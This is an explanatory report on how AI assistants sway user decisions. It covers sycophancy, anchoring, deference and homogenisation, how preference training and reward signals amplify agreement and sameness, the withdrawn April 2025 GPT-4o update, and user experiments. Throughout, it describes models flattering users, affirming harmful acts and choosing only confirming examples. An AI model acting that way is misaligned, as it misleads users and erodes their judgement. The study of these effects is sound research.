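# How AI assistants shape user decisions through sycophancy, homogenisation and anchoring

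## What counts as influence on a decision, and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a conversational or coding tool built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to produce text. People ask assistants which phone to buy, how to answer a difficult email, which software library to use and what to charge for their work, often before they have decided. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital pointed out in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) that the number of people may be lower, since someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists study how this advice affects users' decisions.

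### One price, four processes

A user's initial leaning is the option they favour before consulting an assistant. For example, a woman who makes lamps and sells them online might have £100 in mind as the price of a new one.

Suppose a user says she is thinking of a price of £100 and asks whether that sounds right. The assistant calls it a smart price, though it would have suggested £140 if she hadn't mentioned a figure. This is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants.

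Now suppose she has no figure in mind, asks the assistant for one and gets £140. She thinks that is a bit high and settles on £130. Had the assistant suggested £90, she might have settled on £95 for the same lamp. Anchoring means that a person's final judgement stays too close to the first value or solution they see, however good or bad it is as evidence. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in 1974.

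A seller lists a lamp at £140 because an assistant suggested that price, without reading the assistant's reasoning. The assistant had priced the lamp as solid brass, but it is painted steel. The seller has shown deference, which means adopting the assistant's answer with little or no checking. Deference leads to a good result whenever the answer is right.

Homogenisation means that different users' outputs or choices become more alike than they would be without the assistant. For example, if a thousand lamp makers ask the same assistant what to charge for a similar lamp and all get the answer £140, prices that used to differ from shop to shop will bunch together.

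Different processes can lead to the same final price. A seller who lists an item at the £140 an assistant suggested may have copied the number, thought hard but failed to adjust away from it, or checked it against her costs and found it correct. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment and careful definitions.

### When agreement is sycophancy

Agreement alone isn't evidence of sycophancy, because the user may be right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates this with a subtraction problem. If a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that agrees shows sycophantic agreement, since the answer is 6. Agreeing with a user who wrote 6 would not be sycophantic. Telling the user how fantastic they are is a separate behaviour, sycophantic praise, which can accompany a right or wrong answer.

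The best-known definition of sycophancy in the field also requires a known truth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". Sharma and colleagues later called a response sycophantic when it fits the user's beliefs rather than the truth. This definition works for arithmetic, but it is hard to apply to questions with no known correct answer, such as what a lamp should cost.

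Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, proposed a test that can do without one. It has three conditions, and a response must meet all of them:

1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a picture of themselves.
2. The response shifts towards that cue.
3. The shift costs the response some of its epistemic integrity, meaning its grounding in evidence, its scrutiny of the user's premises, its honesty about uncertainty or its coverage of the alternatives.

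If the assistant works through the lamp maker's costs and her competitors' prices and arrives at £100, it meets only the first condition, even if its tone is warm. If it skips the costs and answers £100 because she sounded keen on that price, it meets all three. The test also covers cases where the assistant never explicitly agrees with her. She might ask for a plan to market the lamp at £100, and the assistant might write one without mentioning that the price barely covers the materials. Or it might suggest £140, then lower the figure to £100 when she replies "are you sure?", although she has offered no new information.

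The third condition is the weak point because it depends on someone judging how good the reasoning was, and Li and colleagues have so far tried it on only 48 items. A more mechanical method is to give the assistant the same question with and without the user's leaning and measure the gap, here £40. This detects the shift reliably if the question is repeated enough times, but it cannot show whether the shift was unwarranted. A lamp maker knows something about her customers, so her £100 is itself evidence, and an assistant would be right to move a little towards it.

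### Weight on advice

For numerical decisions, psychologists have a standard measure of how far advice moves a person. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

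If the lamp maker starts at £100, is advised £140 and ends at £130, the weight she gives the advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 30/40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway to it, and 1 that she adopted it fully. *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022) gives a business example with the same weight. A manager values a company at $300 million, an AI system suggests $320 million, and the manager moves to $315 million.

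Neither 0.75 is good or bad in itself. Advice exists to change decisions, and someone who knows less than her adviser ought to move. How far she ought to move has an exact answer in one simple case, where both estimates are right on average and their errors have nothing to do with each other. Write σ for the typical size of an error. The most accurate weight is then

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{first}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{first}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{advice}}^2}$$

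If the lamp maker's guesses typically miss by £20 and the assistant's by £10, the best weight to give the assistant's guess is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, and she got it nearly right. If the errors are reversed, the best weight is 0.2, and she moved much too far.

In practice nobody knows these error sizes, so people have to guess whom to believe. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) found that, over a sizeable range of weighting errors and differences in ability, imperfect weighting still beat plain averaging, and it beat picking one of the two estimates by more. Researchers' older worry was that people listen too little. According to Lee and colleagues, people tend to move only about 30 to 35% of the way towards advice from others, partly because their own first estimate also acts as an anchor, and this can make them less accurate.

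Sycophancy violates the formula's assumption that the two errors are independent. If the assistant reads her "£100" and moves its own estimate towards it, its error is partly a copy of hers, and averaging the two estimates does not cancel the error they share.

Weight on advice cannot be calculated when the assistant endorses her £100 estimate, because the advice equals the first estimate and the denominator is zero. The endorsement may still have influenced her a good deal by stopping her from reconsidering. The measure also fails for anchoring on the assistant's number, because a person who asks before forming a view has no first estimate. To measure anchoring, experimenters give different people different opening numbers and compare their final estimates.

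### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Some decisions do have a right answer, such as whether the lamp maker must charge sales tax on an order from abroad. In these cases, researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Both terms describe what people do, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this is different from trust. To save time, for example, a seller may follow an assistant she distrusts.

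*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and set out every combination of first decision, advice and final decision. Ten of the experiments used the advice and the final decision to label the combinations. Another ten used only cases where the advice contradicted the first decision.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Label from advice and final decision | Label when advice contradicts the first decision |
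|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | none |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | none |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
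| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | none |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | none |

The top row is hard to classify because the person was wrong, the assistant agreed, and the person stayed wrong. Calling this over-reliance attributes to the assistant an error the person might have made anyway. The stricter labels leave the case out on a sound principle, stated in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision already matches the advice. But these are exactly the cases in which a sycophantic assistant can influence people. An experiment that scores only changes of mind will miss those who would have caught their own mistake if the assistant hadn't agreed with them.

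Simpler measures have the same problem. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice, so it includes people who had already made that decision before seeing the advice. The switch fraction is the share of people who abandon their first decision after seeing the advice, so it doesn't count people who already agreed.

All but two of the 22 experiments used a two-step design, in which people decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, so that any change could be measured. This makes the experiments less realistic. Many people ask an assistant because they have not worked out an answer, and having to commit to one first may make them less willing to change it. Twenty of the experiments also relied on novices, and seven simulated the AI system.

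Influence is harder to define and measure in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify a user who accepts an assistant's argument for option A but then picks B. Over a long exchange, the assistant may also determine which options the user considers without ever recommending one. They suggest judging reliance by outcomes instead, so that over-reliance would mean relying on the assistant and not getting the result the user wanted. This suits open-ended tasks better, but it makes the measure depend partly on luck. If the lamp maker followed good pricing advice and happened to have a bad month, that would count as over-reliance.

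### One seller and a thousand sellers

Sycophancy, anchoring and deference affect an individual's decision. Homogenisation is visible only when many people's decisions are compared, so no one could notice it from their own decisions alone.

Weight on advice connects the two levels. Suppose the thousand lamp makers start with prices between £80 and £160, are all advised to charge £140, and all give that advice a weight of 0.75. The seller at £80 moves to £125 and the seller at £160 moves to £145, so the range of prices shrinks from £80 to £20. Each seller may now have a better price. But if £140 was a mistake, most are now wrong in the same direction, and the unusual prices that would have revealed the mistake are gone.

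A sycophantic assistant would instead preserve the spread of prices, by assuring the £80 seller that £80 is right and the £160 seller that £160 is right. So evidence that an assistant strongly influences individuals does not show that it makes them more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with an LLM and then wrote advice about it. Their texts were closer in wording and meaning to the messages their own LLM had sent them than to matched comparison messages, yet the experiment detected no convergence across participants. The dilemma itself strongly shaped what everyone wrote, so some similarity between participants would be expected even without an LLM.

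### The comparison group

Experimenters can't observe the lamp maker setting the same price both with and without the assistant. They therefore randomly assign some people to use an assistant and others to a comparison group, then measure the difference between the groups' average decisions. The meaning of that difference depends on what the comparison group gets.

Researchers can measure the effect of access to an assistant by comparing people who use one with people who don't. To measure the effect of agreeableness among people who would consult an assistant anyway, they can compare users of an agreeable assistant with users of a more critical one. Cheng and colleagues used this second comparison in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with one of two models. The researchers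 instructed the sycophantic model to respond as someone who found the user's actions reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. The design isolates agreement, but a difference between the two groups could come from the influence of flattery or from criticism pushing people in the opposite direction. Only a third group, with no conversation, could separate these effects.

Comparing the assistant with a human adviser shows whether it is better or worse than the person one might have asked instead, though the choice of human matters. Cheng and colleagues found LLMs more sycophantic than people, but Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the human replies in that study came overwhelmingly from Reddit, a forum where arguing is the norm.

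Maier and colleagues ran an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They did so after a live chat with ChatGPT, after a live chat with a human adviser, or with no advice. ChatGPT affirmed the user's plan in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Users also rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, ChatGPT's average rating was higher than about four in five of the ratings given to human advisers.

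Donations averaged £25.80 after the assistant's advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, differences that chance could explain. Maier and colleagues had preregistered this comparison, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting the data and could not pick a more favourable analysis afterwards.

The no-advice group is needed because similar donations in the two advice groups could have meant that both advisers moved people equally far. Comparison with people who had talked to nobody suggests that neither adviser moved them much. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the average donation after the assistant's advice was still £4.60, or 15%, below the average without advice, and the data were only about 2.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The groups also differed in more than the advice, since only the two advice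 groups had stated a provisional split before chatting. The 87% is a rate of affirmation. Whether it is also a rate of sycophancy in Li and colleagues' sense depends on what the assistant left out in order to affirm, and a split between oneself and a charity has no correct answer to check against.

In the same experiment, the researchers also put the donation question directly to the model, without a user, and it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversations where it suggested a sum, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model arrived at these lower sums by accommodating the people it was talking to, which testing it alone would not have shown.

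## How training makes assistants agreeable and alike

Every AI assistant starts as a base model, which predicts how text continues. If the lamp maker asked a base model whether £100 was a good price, it might answer her or continue with three more questions like hers. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, much of which rewards the answers people like best.

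### From raters' choices to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a base model to be an assistant. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, which are rated using reward signals, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely.

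In the classic version, the ratings come from human comparisons:

1. Raters read a request with two answers and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards the high scores.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

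$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters split evenly. If one has an advantage of 1, they choose it about 73% of the time.

A reward model is only a rough copy of human taste, and an assistant that chased its scores without limit could end up writing odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from the known solution to this trade-off:

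$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here x is the request, y is a possible answer and π is the probability that the model gives it. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. A high β keeps the tuned model close to the original, while a low β lets small differences in reward have large effects.

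Suppose the original model would agree with the lamp maker's £100 in 30% of its answers and question it in the other 70%. Suppose also that raters' preference for agreement gives it a reward advantage of 1, and that β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the weight of agreement by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. This raises the weight of agreement to 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22, while the weight of questioning stays at 0.70, so the tuned model agrees with her about 76% of the time.

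Now suppose many lamp makers ask for a theme for their next design. The original model gives each of ten ideas 10% of the time. Raters find one idea, a mushroom lamp, more familiar than the rest, so it gets the same advantage of 1. Its weight rises to 0.74, while the other nine keep a combined weight of 0.90, so its share rises from 10% to about 45%. The chance that two lamp makers get the same idea rises from 10% to 24%.

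The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a reward for agreement favours a different answer for each user, while a reward for familiarity favours the same answer for everyone. The effect also depends heavily on β:

| β | Agreeable answer, originally 30% | Familiar idea, originally 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 86% |

Training can exaggerate raters' preferences as well as copy them. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and raters prefer one of them 73% of the time. With β at 1, the tuned model gives the preferred answer 73% of the time, but with β at 0.5 this rises to 88%. Real training combines several rewards and may stop well short of the ideal solution, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

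### How much raters like agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides early evidence that raters reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task, then looked for its source in existing data on human preferences. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and tuning answers to score higher with a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

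More recent work suggests that the preference is modest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an LLM score the agreeableness of responses in three public datasets on a scale from 0 to 6. In a check on 299 examples, the LLM's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time. The researchers then counted how often raters preferred the more agreeable response.

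| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open platform) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. For valid factual claims, agreeable responses had an advantage of about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own messages, which may explain their stronger preference for agreement, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

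A modest preference for agreeable responses can still matter after training. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was 1.43 times as likely to be the more agreeable one as the less agreeable one. If agreeableness alone explained that ratio, the formula with β at 0.5 would raise the probability of an agreeable answer from 30% to 47%. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives 34%. These figures are illustrations, since the preferred responses may also have been clearer or better informed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also worry that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may be rewarded for agreeing with good reason, and still learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

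Developers can also replace human raters with an LLM that follows a written list of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 of 3,602 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under instructions that either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the values were emphasised than when they were played down. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. A well-meant instruction to be supportive can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but the effect was small and the researchers had deliberately looked for values that would produce it.

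### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of the company's two accounts, said OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its longer account, from 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not quantify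 each change's contribution.

The formula shows how a change in weights could have such an effect. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and thumbs ratings add 2. With β at 0.5 and only the main signal in use, the probability of a flattering answer falls from 30% to 5%. If the developer instead gives each signal half the weight, the answer gains a net 0.5 points and its probability rises from 30% to 54%. These invented numbers illustrate how adding one useful signal can cancel the effect of another.

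OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly" off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the sycophantic answers that the new reward had encouraged were likely to score well.

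The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the withdrawn model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

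OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. In a similar later test of 14 models by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, more than twice the effect of their judge instructions. Training is therefore only part of the explanation, because the same model can become more agreeable when it has information about the user.

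### Sycophancy in newer models

Developers have since reported lower rates. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a leaderboard page, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5-main and 4 for GPT-5-thinking. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A model that discouraged every plan would score well on a test that only counted flattery.

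Rates of sycophancy can also vary considerably between topics. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted figures from Anthropic's study of people asking Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Few questions on either subject have answers that the assistant or user could look up.

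These results suggest real progress between GPT-4o and the models of mid-2026. They do not cover Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which date from September 2026, so they do not show whether the newest models have improved further. They also cannot be used to rank one company's models against another's, because the tests differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. After the GPT-4o update, it seems sensible to apply the same caution to any developer's scores.

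### Why familiar answers win

The mushroom lamp example depends on raters liking one idea more than nine others. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters tend to prefer the most typical answer, and call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people come to like things they have seen before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. A rater choosing between two equally good answers may therefore pick the more conventional one.

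To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with the same correctness rating, and measured how typical each response was by its probability under a base model. Raters gave the more typical responses higher helpfulness scores. The estimated strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where 0 means no bias. Some of the preference may have been for clearer writing, since the pairs were matched for correctness but not for clarity.

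If the reward contains α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability, the formula for the tuned model becomes:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}} \propto \pi_{\text{original}}^{\,\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The term r_true is the answer's actual usefulness. Where several answers are equally useful, only the power γ matters, and any bias makes it greater than 1. For example, the original model might suggest four equally good lamp themes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With α and β both at 0.5, γ is 2, so training squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%. The themes end up at about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, so the most common theme gains and the rarest loses most of its share, even though they are equally good. The value of γ in a real assistant is uncertain, partly because the researchers estimated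 α from the average probability per token, or piece of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Training can make a model give the same answer almost every time. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a model that told the same coffee joke five times out of five. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. The researchers traced this to post-training for following instructions.

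Models can lose variety at different stages of training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and that DPO, a method that trains directly on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model, reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that in some model families the largest loss comes during supervised fine-tuning, and that some models are more varied than the human text they should resemble. The examples in the training data can matter too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

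Sameness is often desirable. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of water should get the same answer. Dhingra (2026) points out in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that users want consistent answers to factual questions and consistent refusals of dangerous requests, and that variety is valuable mainly in tasks such as brainstorming.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known study of sameness in open-ended tasks is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested more than 70 models, and their main results cover 25. They gave each model 100 real requests with many possible good answers and collected 50 responses to each request. Software converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the researchers could compare any two. A similarity near 1 means that two responses are very close in meaning.

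In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Some of the similarity was in wording. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Responses also shared underlying ideas. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

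Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements of responses, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer even though users don't prefer it. The researchers did not establish why the models were alike, but named shared training data and text copied from other models as possible causes.

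In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to the original study's baseline, which was the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, since they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, for example by comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

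Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time-metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and the weaver in only 3.3%. This contradicts the picture of two main clusters, but responses are still very similar when four-fifths of them use the same image. Of the 12 topics they tried, however, time produced the least variety within each model, which made it an unusually favourable example for showing sameness.

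People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect a human habit. Typicality bias would make them exaggerate it. If the original model chose the river half the time and ten other images 5% of the time each, a γ of 2 would raise the river's share to 91%. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot, but they suspected that most of the supposedly human answers came from LLMs. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports such a comparison for other creative tasks, in which the answers of 22 models were more alike than those of 102 people.

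## What agreeable advice does to beliefs and choices

An agreeable assistant can mislead a careful user without telling her anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this can happen when she reasons correctly from the evidence she sees but wrongly assumes it is a fair sample.

### True examples and false confidence

Suppose the lamp maker thinks there is a 50% chance that only brass lamps sell well and a 50% chance that brass and painted steel lamps sell equally well. She tells the assistant that she thinks brass is what sells and asks for some bestselling lamps. It names three real bestsellers, all of them brass.

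Every bestseller is brass if her theory is right, but only half are if the alternative is right. A brass lamp is therefore twice as likely under her theory, so seeing one doubles the odds that the theory is right. Three brass lamps move the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and then 8:1, which raises her confidence from 50% to 67%, 80% and finally 89%.

She would be right to reason this way if the assistant had picked three bestsellers at random. But it picked lamps to match her theory, and it would have found three brass ones even if steel sold just as well, so the lamps are no evidence either way and her confidence should stay at 50%.

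Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. They assume that users name each theory as often as they believe it, that the assistant draws its example from whichever theory the user names, and that users treat the example as a fair sample. The average belief across users then stays where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here h is any theory, d₀ is what users knew at the start, d₁ is the assistant's example, and p is the probability users assign to the theory.

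Individual users can still move a long way. In a hypothetical group of a thousand lamp makers, everyone starts out 50% confident that only brass lamps sell. Half of them tell the assistant that only brass sells, see three brass lamps and end up 89% confident. The other half say that brass and steel both sell, so the assistant picks three lamps at random from both. Seven times out of eight, at least one lamp is steel, which rules out the brass theory and takes the user's confidence to 0%. Otherwise all three are brass and the user ends at 89%, so this half averages 11%. Whichever theory is true, the average across all thousand is still 50%, but two groups that began with the same belief now average 89% and 11%.

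### The number-rule experiment

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the underlying rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied a new set of numbers. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, but can learn from 2-8-14 that the guess is wrong, because it fits only the true rule.

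| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked, with no instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but not how to choose numbers, and 11.8% found the rule.

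The chatbot without instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and nearly all of them were wrong. Random numbers worked about five times as well, because they often contradicted guesses that participants would not have thought to question.

The comparison with random numbers is the most convincing part of the experiment. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting guesses, 8.4% against 14.1%, could be due to chance. Dropout may also have affected the results, since 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. The task also suits the theory unusually well, because the most natural guesses are narrower than the true rule, so examples that fit them conceal the mistake. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether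 the ordinary chatbot was worse than no chatbot.

### Approval in personal conflicts

Most advice is about messier questions than number rules. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (final version in *Science*, March 2026), Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They reported that the models approved 49% more often than people did.

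The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points, though some readers have taken it as a relative increase. Human advisers approved in 39% of cases, while the preprint's figures for the individual models average 87% on the 3,027 open questions about personal advice. That is a difference of 48 points, and it means the models approved more than twice as often as people. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* described a model as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view, which would put the models' approval rate at only about 58%.

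These percentages leave out most of the answers. Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, because their human checkers could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. Including every reply gives a different picture:

| Who answered | Explicitly approved | Explicitly disapproved | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

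The models approved about twice as often as people did, but the gap in disapproval was larger, with people disapproving about six times as often as the models. Some of this gap may be because most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people are often blunt.

The models also responded to 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and sided with the poster in 51% of them. A third set contained 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature. When the models gave an explicit verdict on these, they approved 47% of the time. Cheng and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the models included GPT-5 and GPT-4o but none of the current ones.

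They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. The third was the live chat described earlier, in which participants discussed their own conflicts with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table gives the difference approval made on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
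|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

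Neither making the reply friendlier nor labelling it as AI-written changed these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI system had written it, but they were no less influenced by it.

The approving chatbot's failure to mention the other person's point of view may partly explain the effect. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of its replies raised that point of view, while the disapproving chatbot raised it much more often. A user who hears only reasons why she was right may see less need to apologise.

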